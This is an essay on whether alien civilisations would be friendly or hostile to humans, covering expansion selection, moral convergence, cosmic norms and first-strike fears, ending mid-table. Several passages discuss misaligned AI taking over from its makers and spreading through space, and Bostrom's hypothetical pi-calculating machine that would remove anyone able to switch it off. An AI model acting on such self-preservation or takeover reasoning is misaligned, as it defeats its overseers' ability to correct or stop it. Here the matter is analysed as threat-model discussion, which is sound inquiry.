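Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* generalises Hanson's thesis ("grabby" is Hanson's word for expansionist civilisations). It holds that some values lead to more expansion than others, so we should expect the civilisations that control the most space to hold the values that favour expansion. Buhler calls this trivially true and says the real question is how strong the effect is. He also distinguishes selection within a civilisation, where its most expansionist members come to control most of its resources, from selection between civilisations, where the most expansionist ones take the most territory.

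Buhler expects selection within civilisations to be much stronger than selection between them, unless a civilisation fixes its values early on. Humans today can get by with almost any beliefs and desires, but he doubts, following Hanson, that this would be true of people competing to colonise space.

Carl Shulman gave the main counter-argument in 2012, using two imaginary civilisations. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread. The Eudaimonians can still compete, because they too can spread as fast as possible and start making happy people only when no empty galaxies are left within reach.

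An instruction to make happy people later would add very little to the vast amount of information that a ship must already carry to cross space and build copies of itself. Shulman suggests that it might slow the ship by one part in a trillion, which would leave the Eudaimonians a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts after ten billion light years.

The expansion of the universe limits the race, because galaxies beyond a certain distance are already receding too fast for anyone to reach. A tiny handicap therefore need not be decisive, as it would be if the race went on forever. Machines can also check copies of their instructions against one another, so the Eudaimonians' values need not mutate along the way as genes do. Hanson largely accepted the argument, but noted that waiting so long takes great foresight and self-control. One reply was that it is easier to design a probe to be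 patient than to find such patience in a person.

Buhler finds the argument thought-provoking but "far from unassailable". He thinks it works less well for a species that wants to avoid causing suffering, because such a species can't put off all its worries until the end and would have to consider some in advance, such as whether its machines could suffer. A commenter compared advanced technology to a mountain top. If many paths lead up, a species with scruples can avoid those that require doing something terrible, but if the only path requires it, only species willing to do it will reach the top.

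How much a civilisation loses by having scruples depends on who its rivals are. If it spent 10,000 years thinking before it set off, it would lose at most 10,000 light years to a neighbour hundreds of millions of light years away. But a rival faction on the same planet could take a good part of the galaxy in that time. In either case, the civilisation should lose little by leaving inhabited planets alone, provided they are rare. If one star in a million has natives, avoiding them means giving up a millionth of the stars.

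Another reason selection between civilisations is probably weak is that nobody can travel faster than light. A civilisation that expands at 79% of a rival's speed fills about half as much space in the same time, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. At 99% of the rival's speed, it fills 97% as much. One commenter on Buhler's post suggested that if very efficient engines are possible, even a mildly expansionist civilisation would travel close to the speed of light. Another guessed that selection between civilisations is extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak.

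Shulman's argument applies equally to unfriendly and friendly values. A civilisation that wanted to fill the universe with prime-numbered heaps of rock could also spread first and build heaps later. If he is right, expansion leaves the mixture of values largely unchanged. In the running example, if one in ten surviving species expands, regardless of its values, then 23 friendly and 48 unfriendly species expand, and the friendly share stays at 32%. If unfriendly species are twice as likely to expand as friendly ones, the friendly share falls to 19%.

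### Who would reach us

Any aliens who visit us will come from species that leave their home planets. This makes them a biased sample of alien species, even if expansion doesn't change anyone's values. A species that is content with its own planet won't come here, whether it is gentle or brutal.

The bias could be extreme. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) divides civilisations into loud ones, which expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they control, and quiet ones, which fail to do at least one of these. The paper's argument starts with "hard steps", stages in the evolution of advanced life that would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If life on a planet has to pass n hard steps, its chance of passing them all within a time T is proportional to T^n. With the paper's middle estimate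 of six steps, life has 64 times the chance on a planet that stays habitable twice as long.

Most advanced life should therefore appear late, on planets that last much longer than Earth, so humans seem strangely early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that loud civilisations will eventually fill the universe, and that a species like ours has to appear before they arrive because it can't arise in space they already control. The researchers estimate that loud civilisations control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we might meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

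They also ask how many quiet civilisations there could be if loud ones develop from them. Even if quiet civilisations last a million years on average, we should expect another to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 becomes loud. If so few become loud, we can learn very little from the values of a typical species about those of the rare one that might arrive here. If a much larger share become loud, there are probably no quiet neighbours to find.

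We can't infer the loud civilisations' values from the model. It also assumes that they all expand at the same speed, which rules out the competition between civilisations that Buhler describes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges the link between expansion and visibility. Machines might spread without visibly changing a galaxy, in which case an empty-looking sky would be evidence against loud expansion but not quiet expansion.

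Aliens that we discovered by radio would be a different sample from those that visited us. Baum and colleagues note that slowly expanding civilisations could still send messages or let us detect them. The arguments about peaceful, sustainable survivors may therefore apply better to aliens we detect from afar than to aliens that come here.

### When the heirs are machines

Even if a species gets through all of this, it might build a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, that takes over and spreads through space in its place. Aldred calls the move to artificial minds a "curveball" because such a machine could bypass the earlier steps. Its makers evolved social feelings, learned from their culture to keep promises, and may have survived their worst weapons through restraint, but the machine need not have inherited any of these traits.

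Aldred therefore expects the values of misaligned AIs to be closer to the even spread he started with. How close depends partly on whether alignment nearly succeeds or fails completely. Gyges's point about human data is also relevant, because alien engineers might train their machines on records of their own species, and the machines could then end up with distorted versions of alien values instead of arbitrary goals. Even those values might not benefit us, since the machines' makers might not care about humans.

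Not every machine that destroyed its makers would expand into space. Some might be able to win a war but not run an economy afterwards, and would die out with their makers or soon after. A machine that survived would have good reason to expand if it wanted anything that takes matter and energy, such as paperclips.

Soares's "wild guess", for which he says he doesn't have much of an argument, is that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He thinks the alignment problem is "hard but not that hard", and that many species may be cleverer or better coordinated than humans when they reach our level of technology. He would be inclined to guess lower, except that humans, the only such species we know of, seem to him determined to destroy themselves.

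One of Soares's examples is a species with a hive mind, which could take its time building AI because it would have no rivals to beat. That is plausible, but hive species would probably fail the first of his conditions for wide concern, so the species best able to control their machines might be among the least likely to care about us.

Soares also expects evolved aliens to have more in common with us than a misaligned AI would. Evolution would have shaped them much as it shaped us, by rewarding whatever survived and multiplied, often in groups. Developers reward an AI for doing well at tasks they have chosen, so it will probably develop different wants. Soares doesn't think developers could make an AI's wants similar to ours by putting many AIs together and rewarding the ones that multiplied. The machines would still be built very differently from animals, and their artificial environment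 would differ from a natural one in ways nobody had planned. He finds it equally plausible that human and alien values overlap a lot or hardly at all, but he considers a large overlap between human values and a misaligned AI's implausible.

To add his guess to the running example, suppose a third of the surviving species lose control to a misaligned AI. Suppose also that none of these AIs is friendly and all of them expand, while only one in ten of the other species expands.

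| Stage | Friendly species | Unfriendly species | Misaligned AIs | Friendly share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming technological | 250 | 750 | 0 | 25% |
| After the risk of self-destruction | 226 | 477 | 0 | 32% |
| After building AI | 151 | 318 | 234 | 21% |
| Expanding through space | 15 | 32 | 234 | 5% |

Machines make up a third of the civilisations after the third stage but more than four fifths of those that expand. The fall in the friendly share from 21% to 5% depends heavily on the assumption that most evolved species do not expand. If they all did, the share would remain at 21%. It would also be higher than 5% if many of the machines died out with their makers.

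Soares's guess also fits badly with a galaxy full of quiet aliens. If a third of technological species produced a machine that spread visibly through space, the chance of a quiet civilisation giving rise to a loud one would be thousands of times higher than the one in 10,000 Hanson and colleagues calculated. Our galaxy would then probably contain no other technological species, and the nearest aliens of any kind would be very far away.

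A species that keeps control of its AI could use it to lock in its values before its colonists start competing with one another, which would prevent most of the selection that Hanson and Buhler describe. Its machines could then carry those values across billions of light years almost unchanged. Any concern for strangers that the species had when it built the machines could survive too, but if it had none, later competition and experience would be unlikely to create it.

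## Would intelligent species arrive at the same morality?

A species that evolved with no concern for strangers might still come to care about them through reasoning. Aliens who share none of our ancestry or biology would presumably agree with us about prime numbers. If morality is like mathematics in this respect, they might come to agree with us about right and wrong too. Friendly aliens could then be common even if evolution rarely makes a species kind to outsiders.

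People who expect intelligent species to arrive at the same morality give different reasons. Some believe there are moral truths that any good enough reasoner would find. Others see morality as a set of rules that every society needs in order to hold together. Still others expect advanced civilisations to develop norms for dealing with one another, possibly without ever meeting.

### Moral truths that any species could find

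Moral realism is the view that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. *Morality is objective*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of hitting a baby with a hammer. A realist holds that this is wrong even if the attacker and the rest of society approve. Anti-realists deny that any act is right or wrong independently of what people think. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, about 62% accepted or leaned towards realism and 26% towards anti-realism.

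If realism is true, every species has the same moral truths to find, however different its starting point. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended a version of this in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They took their main principle from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that, viewed impartially, no individual's good matters more than anyone else's. Evolution easily explains why we favour our children and return favours, and we would probably feel that way whether or not it was right. The belief that a stranger's good matters as much as our own is harder to explain by evolution, because acting on it would leave us with fewer offspring. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that we reached the principle by reasoning. Our ancestors evolved the ability to reason because it helped them survive, but we can also use it to reach conclusions that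 don't help us survive.

Aliens who could reason well enough to build a spacecraft could presumably follow the same argument. A moral realist quoted in *Morality isn't objective*, a forum discussion, argues that evolution made us "super smart" and that we then worked out the moral truths, much as we worked out logic.

However, there is no agreed way to check a moral claim, whereas mathematicians can check one another's proofs and an engineer's miscalculation may make a bridge collapse. A sceptic in the same discussion complained that judging whether a moral claim is plausible just means judging how intuitive it is, which is not a reliable way to find the truth. Aliens might have different intuitions, and we would have no neutral way to tell which species was mistaken.

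Sidgwick thought it was just as reasonable for people to pursue their own good, and he never found an argument that settled the matter. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that evolution explains why self-interest seems reasonable to us, so we should trust that intuition less. But evolution may also explain the appeal of Sidgwick's principle. Soares suggests that our ancestors' fondness for those around them spilled over onto strangers. If so, people who dislike inconsistency could easily extend that feeling into a belief that everyone matters equally. An alien without the feeling might understand the argument and still see no reason to accept its conclusion.

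Derek Parfit tried to show that moral philosophers disagree less than they seem to. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival traditions support the same principles. One tradition judges acts by their results, one asks which principles everyone could will, and one asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. He compared their defenders to climbers going up different sides of one mountain. If he was right, human disagreement is weaker evidence against moral truth than it appears. But many philosophers doubt that the traditions converge, and even if they do, all three were developed by humans, so other intelligent species might not reach the same principles.

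Even a species that discovered the moral truth and lived by it might harm us. Suppose the truth is that everyone should produce as much happiness as possible. Aliens who knew this would give weight to human happiness, so they would count as friendly, but they might still replace us with beings who could turn the same sunlight into more happiness. If the truth included a duty to respect other people's choices, the aliens would probably leave us alone. If moral realism is true, species could come to share values, but we can't tell whether they would harm us without knowing what the moral truth is.

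### From knowing what is right to doing it

Even if moral beliefs motivate action, other desires might outweigh them, as Bostrom said in defending the orthogonality thesis. Many people believe that factory farming is wrong but still buy its products, and an alien species might similarly believe the correct moral theory but do very little to follow it.

Buhler, who formulated the grabby values selection thesis, is sympathetic to some forms of moral realism. But in *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference* (2023), he argues that any civilisation is fairly unlikely to end up acting on a moral truth, and that the most expansionist civilisations are even less likely to. For this to happen, there has to be a moral truth, and the civilisation has to find it, accept it even if it is unwelcome, act on it competently and keep acting on it. If each of these five conditions has an 80% chance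 of being met, given that the earlier ones have been, the chance of meeting all five is about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3%.

Splitting an event into enough steps can make almost anything look improbable. A realist could answer that a civilisation that lasts a million years has many chances to find the moral truth, and that its members will probably act on it if they care enough to look. The extra pessimism about expansionist civilisations also depends on how much moral scruples slow expansion. If Shulman is right that a civilisation can spread first and pursue its other aims later, a morally serious one might not expand much more slowly than the rest.

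*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers whether humanity's descendants will aim at what is good. An earlier essay in the series argued that, unless people make a serious and coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes, only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a very good future need not be extremely unlikely, because people might aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. A moral truth could guide a civilisation, human or alien, in the same way.

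Moral truth would guide a civilisation only if most of those with power found it and cared about it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, lists several ways this could fail. If there is a moral truth, people might resist learning it, or learn it and have little motivation to follow it. If there isn't one, they would have to reach the same view just by reflecting on what they already valued, which seems improbable because ethics has many "free parameters". Two people could agree that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experience is best. Competition could also determine the outcome regardless of what anyone wanted, a false but catchy idea could prevail, or an early generation could fix the choices open to later ones.

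The essay is about people, who have similar brains and can talk to one another. Two species that evolved separately would be even less likely to agree if there were no moral truth to discover, because they would start from different values, but if there were one, that difference might not matter. Someone who expects aliens to become friendly by thinking about ethics is therefore relying heavily on moral realism.

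### Rules that every society needs

Species could also end up with similar moralities because they face similar problems. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. On this view, people need only find ways of living together, which they can do without discovering any moral facts. Societies that don't find them fall apart.

Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory in 2019. They picked seven kinds of behaviour that solve problems of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. They then searched more than 600 anthropological sources on 60 societies for passages that judged any of these behaviours. They found 962 judgements, of which 961 were favourable. The exception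 was in Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where, according to one account, people admired open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid of others. Most of the seven behaviours appeared as moral rules in most of the societies, and they were about equally common in every region.

The researchers searched only for these seven behaviours, so their study can't show that morality consists of nothing else. It also covers only humans, and people in all 60 societies feel gratitude, shame and anger. They might share moral rules because of those emotions rather than because the rules are necessary for cooperation. The theory gives better grounds than the study for expecting similar rules on other planets, because problems of cooperation don't depend on human biology.

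The rules mostly concern people who already deal with one another. A raiding party also needs members who are brave and help their group, so a society could follow all seven rules and still slaughter its neighbours. Two species that both believe in helping "my group" would still disagree about whom to help. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) gives a similar example about machines. If every existing superintelligence wants a high reward for itself, none gains much when humans build another that wants a high reward for itself.

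Morality as cooperation therefore makes it likely that aliens would understand what a promise or a theft is, but it doesn't show that they would think they could wrong a human.

### The answer everyone would guess

In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Critch builds on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling to try to extend rules of this kind to strangers on other worlds. Suppose you and a friend have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow but haven't named a time or place, and the phone network is down. You would probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Each of you would go because you expect the other to, even if neither of you likes the Eiffel Tower.

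Critch applies this to moral questions by imagining that beings from every kind of successful civilisation are asked separately whether some behaviour is good or bad. Each tries to give the answer that most of the others will give, and knows that the others are doing the same. Critch calls the most common answer the "cosmic Schelling answer".

Critch's main example is stealing, which he defines as taking resources from an agent without its permission, in a way that upsets everyone's expectations about who controls what. It is easier to imagine a civilisation that condemns stealing than one that openly praises it, because nobody can carry out a long plan without being able to count on having the materials, and if stealing were praised, everyone would have to devote so much to guarding their possessions. Any intelligent being could notice this difference and would expect the others to notice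 it too, so they would all settle on calling stealing "bad". Critch thinks the same reasoning would lead them to condemn killing and lying, and to approve of healing and mutually beneficial trade.

He also thinks these rules apply at every scale. Cells in a body, people in a town and civilisations in a galaxy all do better if they don't steal from one another, so a larger society can adopt the rule its members already use. Rules that help civilisations grow should also have more followers, because bigger civilisations contain more beings.

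Critch cautions that a being can recognise that "bad" is the expected answer without agreeing with it or acting on it. He mentions communities where everyone would have guessed that the expected answer about premarital sex was "bad", although most people there were having it. He expects that civilisations sometimes invade one another, even though the cosmic answer would be that invasion is "bad".

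The obvious answer might also be wrong. In one of his examples, 20% of the beings favour "bad" for a simple reason, 10% favour "good" for a simple reason, and 70% favour "good" for a reason too complicated for humans to follow. Humans would see only the simple reasons and might guess "bad".

One reader argued in the comments that a civilisation happy to rob outsiders would find the question badly put. If you asked separately about stealing from one's own group and stealing from others, the expected answers might be "bad" and "good". Critch replied that groups are themselves members of something larger, so stealing between them is still stealing, one level up. That works for towns in a country, but it is less clear for two civilisations that have only just discovered each other, because they have no larger society to damage yet. Another commenter noted that rules also get harder to enforce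 at larger scales.

Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that he often shuts down AI agents that are writing code for him and gives their resources to others. A civilisation might work the same way, with all its agents serving one superintelligence that had conquered its planet. Its members might regard asking permission as a waste of time, or never think of stealing as a moral question. Critch answered that he used the word "stealing" for a very basic rule about boundaries, and that he stipulates that everyone in his game considers the same question. This defends the definition, but Dai's example is still a problem for predicting how aliens will behave, since many of the civilisations that spread through space might be made up of such machines.

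A reader who had lived in Paris for most of his life said he first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame. He put the puzzle to Gemini, Google's AI model, which chose the Eiffel Tower when he asked in English and Notre-Dame when he asked in French. Critch agrees that the answer depends on who is guessing. He hopes a sufficiently varied population would cancel out local quirks, but humans have to imagine that population, and we may fill it with beings who think like us.

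Other commenters asked what protects the weak. One doubted that the universe has norms to stop very powerful beings from flattening much less powerful ones, as people do with grass. Another asked whether exploiting powerless conscious beings is good or bad, and suggested that the cosmic answer is "good". Critch thought it was "bad", because most beings would want some insurance against becoming powerless themselves. He was less sure of this than of his answer about stealing, and he didn't claim to know how many civilisations follow the rule.

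Oliver Habryka asked why anyone should act on the cosmic answer instead of their own considered morality. Critch writes in his essay that acting on the cosmic answer makes an agent easier to trust, wins it more partners and spares it the harm of hostile relations. Like reciprocity, these reasons wouldn't protect humans if we were weak and useless to the aliens, unless somebody more powerful was watching.

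### The cosmic host

Bostrom suggests that there is probably a "cosmic host", a being or group of beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. The host might consist of civilisations that control whole galaxies, people running a simulation in which we live, or gods. His main reason for thinking a host is likely is that there are so many ways for one to exist. For example, if the universe is infinite and roughly the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations, even if none is close to us.

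The members of a host might fight, ignore each other or act as one. Bostrom describes several ways they could come to share norms. All sufficiently enlightened beings might want the same things, or societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves might tend to drift towards the same values. Societies on Earth haven't converged like this, but he considers that weak evidence because advanced societies would live in such different conditions. Civilisations with different values might also agree on rules because they would all lose by fighting, just as two countries at war might both welcome an arbitrator strong enough to stop them.

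He adds that, for all anyone knows, nearly every AI that escapes its makers' intentions might end up with the same goal. The universe would then have widely shared values, but humans wouldn't share them. Agreement among aliens helps us only if their shared values are at least partly compatible with our interests.

Bostrom says little about what the norms would contain. He focuses on how humans should respond to them, and recommends humility. Someone who shares a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who want the window open has a reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to close it. Bostrom thinks we would have similar reasons to respect cosmic norms, as well as selfish reasons if the host could reward or punish us. If there are moral truths, the host would probably know more about them than we do.

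The norms needn't give weak species much protection. Bostrom lists several ways a host might count its members' wishes, including one vote per civilisation and one vote per joule of available energy. Humans use about 20 trillion watts, while the Sun gives off nearly 400 trillion trillion. If votes were counted by the joule, a civilisation that captured all the energy of a Sun-like star would have about 20 trillion votes for each of ours.

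*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), a summary of a longer forum post, describes Bostrom's argument as resting on a ladder of assumptions. They run roughly as follows:

1. Advanced aliens are rational in a sense that we would recognise.
2. At least some of them can coordinate across enormous distances.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens across the universe.
4. Some of those preferences give everyone else a moral or practical reason to comply.
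5. A superintelligence could find out what those preferences are.

Each assumption could fail. Octopuses and ant colonies solve hard problems without reasoning as we do, so intelligent aliens might not weigh promises and consequences as we do either. Coordination is difficult because light takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy. A civilisation on one side would wait 200,000 years for a reply from the other, and couldn't check whether a distant partner was keeping an agreement now. Many civilisations might have no interest in what happens elsewhere, or might prefer to hide.

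The fourth assumption matters most for friendliness. If the members of a host are roughly equal in power, each has a reason to keep to rules that restrain the others, but if one is far stronger than the rest, the "norms" are just that member's orders. Bostrom notes that superintelligent beings would follow cosmic norms when doing so was prudent, but might otherwise need moral motives of their own. A host could therefore restrain an alien civilisation that cared nothing for us, but only if the host wanted to protect species like ours and had the power to do so.

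As for the fifth, a superintelligence might be unable to tell by thought alone whether a host exists. It might need evidence from astronomy, such as signs of other civilisations.

### Cooperating with someone you will never meet

Civilisations that can't communicate might still cooperate if they reason alike. In one thought experiment, you and an exact copy of you are in separate rooms, each with some money. Each of you can give up some of it so that the other receives a larger amount. Whatever your copy does, you are richer if you keep your money. But your copy thinks exactly as you do, so if you decide to give, it will almost certainly give too, and you will both be better off than if you had both refused.

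In 2017 the researcher Caspar Oesterheld applied this reasoning to a universe large enough to contain many civilisations that think as we do but want different things. If we promote their values, that is evidence that they are promoting ours. The idea is known as evidential cooperation in large worlds.

Suppose the other party makes the same choice as you with probability p, whichever choice you make. If you help, you pay c and can expect to receive pb. If you don't, you can expect (1 − p)b. Helping is therefore better when

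(2p − 1)b > c

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, but with similarity of reasoning, 2p − 1, in place of relatedness. If the other gains three times what you lose by helping, you should help anyone whose choice matches yours more than two thirds of the time, including a perfect copy. If p is only 0.51, the other has to gain more than 50 times what you lose. If p is one half, your choice is no evidence about the other's, so you never benefit from helping.

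The argument therefore weakens as minds become less alike. An alien might weigh evidence differently, care about different risks, or reject this way of thinking. Many philosophers reject it because they hold that you should consider only what your choice causes, which excludes anything in a galaxy you will never affect. A civilisation that agreed with them would keep its resources whatever we did.

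AI models provide a small test of how far minds with similar backgrounds agree on moral questions. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) gave several models 30 imaginary scenarios in which they could put human welfare first, reduce suffering or follow cosmic norms. Anthropic's Claude models leaned towards human welfare and OpenAI's GPT models towards reducing suffering. A document that treated cosmic norms as 90% likely to exist made Google's Gemini 3 Pro choose them 17 percentage points more often, but moved Claude Opus 4.6 by only 3. This is weak evidence, because the paper ran most of its tests only three times and the companies deliberately train their models to behave differently. Still, these models all learned from large amounts of human writing, so they have much more in common with one another than we would have with aliens.

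Agents can reason alike without sharing values. If good planning is much the same everywhere, a paperclip maximiser might reason about cooperation as we do. To help distant civilisations, it would need some idea of what they wanted. It would have most reason to serve the values of civilisations that could do a lot for paperclips in return, and ours currently can't.

A civilisation that met us could apply the same reasoning to how the strong treat the weak, and might take its own decision to spare us as evidence that stronger civilisations would spare it. Unlike ordinary reciprocity, this could protect a species that had nothing to offer. What a civilisation would give up by leaving one inhabited planet alone (c) is tiny compared with what it would lose if a stronger neighbour wiped it out (b). Since b might be millions of times larger than c, even a slight similarity in reasoning could be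 enough to justify sparing us. But b has to be multiplied by the chance that a stronger neighbour exists and will ever have to decide whether to spare that civilisation, so one that was sure it had no superiors would have no such reason to spare us.

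## Would aliens with different values harm us?

Different values don't by themselves make aliens dangerous. Aliens who value building heaps with a prime number of rocks, for example, can be harmless. Anyone who argues that aliens would harm us because their values differ from ours still has to explain why beings that neither love nor hate us would do things that hurt us.

### Why indifference might be dangerous

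The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals seek the same means. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom developed the argument in the 2012 paper in which he also defended the orthogonality thesis. Whatever an agent wants, it will probably get more of it if it survives, keeps its present goals, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources.

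Bostrom describes a machine that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. More matter and energy would let it build more computers, so it has a reason to acquire both without limit. It also has a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off or change its goal. It might cooperate with humans for years because that was the best way to get more digits. But if it ever expected to get more digits by destroying humans, Bostrom writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" (quoted in Sharadin, *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*).

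An indifferent alien civilisation could harm us because it wants our planet's matter or sunlight, or because it sees us as a future rival.

Earth is not an obvious target for aliens seeking resources. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, points out that a species able to cross interstellar space must know how to recycle nearly everything aboard its ships, and could live the same way at home. If it did want raw materials, asteroids and gas giants might suit it better than an inhabited planet. This is reassuring if aliens want a limited amount of something, but aliens who wanted as many rock heaps as possible would eventually get to Earth, even if they might start with the asteroids.

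### Objections to instrumental convergence

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow thinks the argument confuses what would be useful to have with what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow therefore asks what a superintelligent agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires.

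He represents an agent's desires as a score for each way the world could turn out. When the scores are drawn at random, every outcome has the same expected score, and knowing one outcome's score doesn't help predict another's. He proves that, for any two acts, such as seizing the Earth and leaving it alone, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one.

With three or more options, some become likelier to be chosen than others. Suppose one act is certain to lead to one outcome, and another might lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability. The second act's value is an average of four scores, which varies half as much as a single score. The certain act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In Gallow's example with three acts, the agent chooses them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time.

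So an agent with random desires is slightly more likely to favour acts that leave less to chance. Gallow finds two other biases, towards keeping one's present desires and towards acts that leave more choices open later. He finds none towards survival, cleverness, technology or resources as such, and concludes that these results give weak support at best to the case for catastrophe.

Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. A machine devoted to calculating pi might strongly prefer not to spend even a second on anything else.

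His result depends on the random draw, which is a poor model of an evolved species. Because the scores are independent, a world with a million paperclips might score highly and a world with a million and one might score terribly. Hardly any agent drawn this way would simply want more of something. But natural selection favours animals that want more food, territory and surviving young, all of which take resources.

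Pessimists about aliens face a difficulty on either view of alien values. If those values are like a random draw, they almost certainly won't match ours, but we lose most of the reason to expect aliens to seize resources. Aliens whose values were shaped by evolution probably do want resources, but they probably also share several of our other motives. But if aliens come here, they belong to a civilisation that expands, so we would already know that it wants something in space, whatever we think of instrumental convergence in general.

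Sharadin, also a philosopher, objects to a different step in Bostrom's argument, the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would "promote" almost any goal. On one account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. On another, promotion depends on how well the act fits the goal. Sharadin argues that neither account supports Bostrom's claim, and that instrumental convergence therefore gives us no reason to be scared. His objection may well defeat the claim about nearly all goals, but we would still be in danger if we met one powerful civilisation that wanted what we have.

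Sharadin also notes that philosophers used to draw more hopeful conclusions from the same kind of reasoning. On one common reading, Immanuel Kant argued that beings with limited powers will sometimes need help, whatever their goals, so they all have a reason to want a world where beings help one another. The argument would apply to aliens who might need our help, but it is much weaker for aliens so powerful that they never would.

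A newer objection is to the claim that agents will protect their goals from change. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be perfectly rational in choosing means to its goals without trying to preserve those goals. If they are right, a civilisation has one less reason to treat outsiders with different ideas as a threat, though it could still fear for its safety.

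### A catalogue of encounters

Baum and colleagues list ways contact could go, partly because earlier writers tended to focus on one outcome that matched their own hopes or fears. They sort the possibilities by their effect on humanity.

| Effect on humanity | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Beneficial | We merely learn that aliens exist; they teach us science, warn us about catastrophes or help with hunger and disease; they attack us and lose |
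| Neutral | They hide, escape our notice, don't want to talk or live too far away; we notice them but find them dull or a mild nuisance |
| Deliberate harm by selfish aliens | They eat us, enslave us or attack us |
| Deliberate harm by impartial aliens | They clear Earth away for a larger project, put our resources to better use or remove us as a threat to others |
| Accidental harm | They bring a disease or an invasive species, crush us by mistake, lose control of an AI or a physics experiment, send us a computer virus or demoralise us |

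Baum and colleagues describe about three times as many harmful contact scenarios as beneficial ones. They warn that this doesn't mean contact is likely to harm us, and they don't estimate any probabilities.

The catalogue is more useful for showing that harm depends only loosely on values. Selfish aliens value only their own kind, yet several of the scenarios in which they harm us are improbable. Our flesh might be indigestible to them, and a species with starships should have better sources of labour than human slaves. The astronomers Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan suggested that aliens might keep us for entertainment because of some talent we don't know we have, as we keep sea lions that can balance a ball.

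Impartial aliens, whom Baum and colleagues call universalist, value the same things wherever they occur, but they could still decide to destroy us. Suppose they cared about every civilisation equally and believed that fast-growing ones tend to wipe out their neighbours. They might notice greenhouse gases building up in our atmosphere, take them as a sign of reckless growth and attack while we were still confined to one planet, in order to protect other civilisations.

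Friendly aliens could also kill us by accident, for example by failing to quarantine their ships properly. A disease that was harmless to them might be lethal here, as European diseases were in the Americas, though alien germs might equally be unable to infect us.

### Fear of a first strike

Two civilisations might fight even if neither wanted anything the other had. Koberlein (2023), in *First contact could turn out well for humanity*, illustrates this with two strangers who meet while lost in the woods. They would do best to look for the way out together. But each knows that the other might knock him out and rob him, and that the other may fear the same from him, so hitting first seems safest. This is called the Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes.

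Liu Cixin's science-fiction novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) extends the idea to the whole universe, and people now use its title for the theory. Civilisations in the novel are like armed hunters in a dark forest. None can be sure what another intends, or how powerful it will be in a few centuries, so they stay hidden and shoot at whatever they find.

The weapons, at least, are plausible. Korhonen calculates that a one-tonne spacecraft travelling at half the speed of light would hit a planet with the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half that of all the world's nuclear weapons. Even a research probe could cause a catastrophe if it was badly steered and hit a planet.

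He takes his reply from the Cold War. In 1954 a study group working for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the United States provoke a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a real menace. The reasoning was the same as in the woods, but the United States didn't act on it, partly because some Soviet bombs would almost certainly have got through.

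Korhonen argues that aliens would be in a similar position. To avoid punishment, an attacker has to find all the right targets, hit them, destroy the victim's ability to strike back for good, and escape the notice of any third civilisation that might decide to get rid of such a dangerous neighbour. If the chances of these are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the chance of punishment is

1 − *abcd*

With 95% confidence in each, the chance of punishment is still 18.5%. With 90% confidence, it is 34%.

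Distance makes such confidence hard to gain. If the galaxy contained 100,000 evenly spread civilisations, neighbours would be about 430 light years apart. An attacker's information would be nearly 900 years out of date when its weapons arrived, and the victims might by then have colonies or weapons of their own. A few survivors could also rebuild. Korhonen writes that a population of 5,000 growing by 1% a year would reach seven billion in a little over 700 years. It would actually take about 1,400 years, but the attacker would still have gained very little time.

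To see when a civilisation would do better to strike first, suppose it values its own destruction at −100 and peaceful contact at +10. The materials and moral reservations involved in an attack count as −1, and there is an 18.5% chance of fatal retaliation, so the average value of attacking is −19.5.

| | The others would have stayed peaceful | The others would have attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Strike first | −19.5 | −19.5 |
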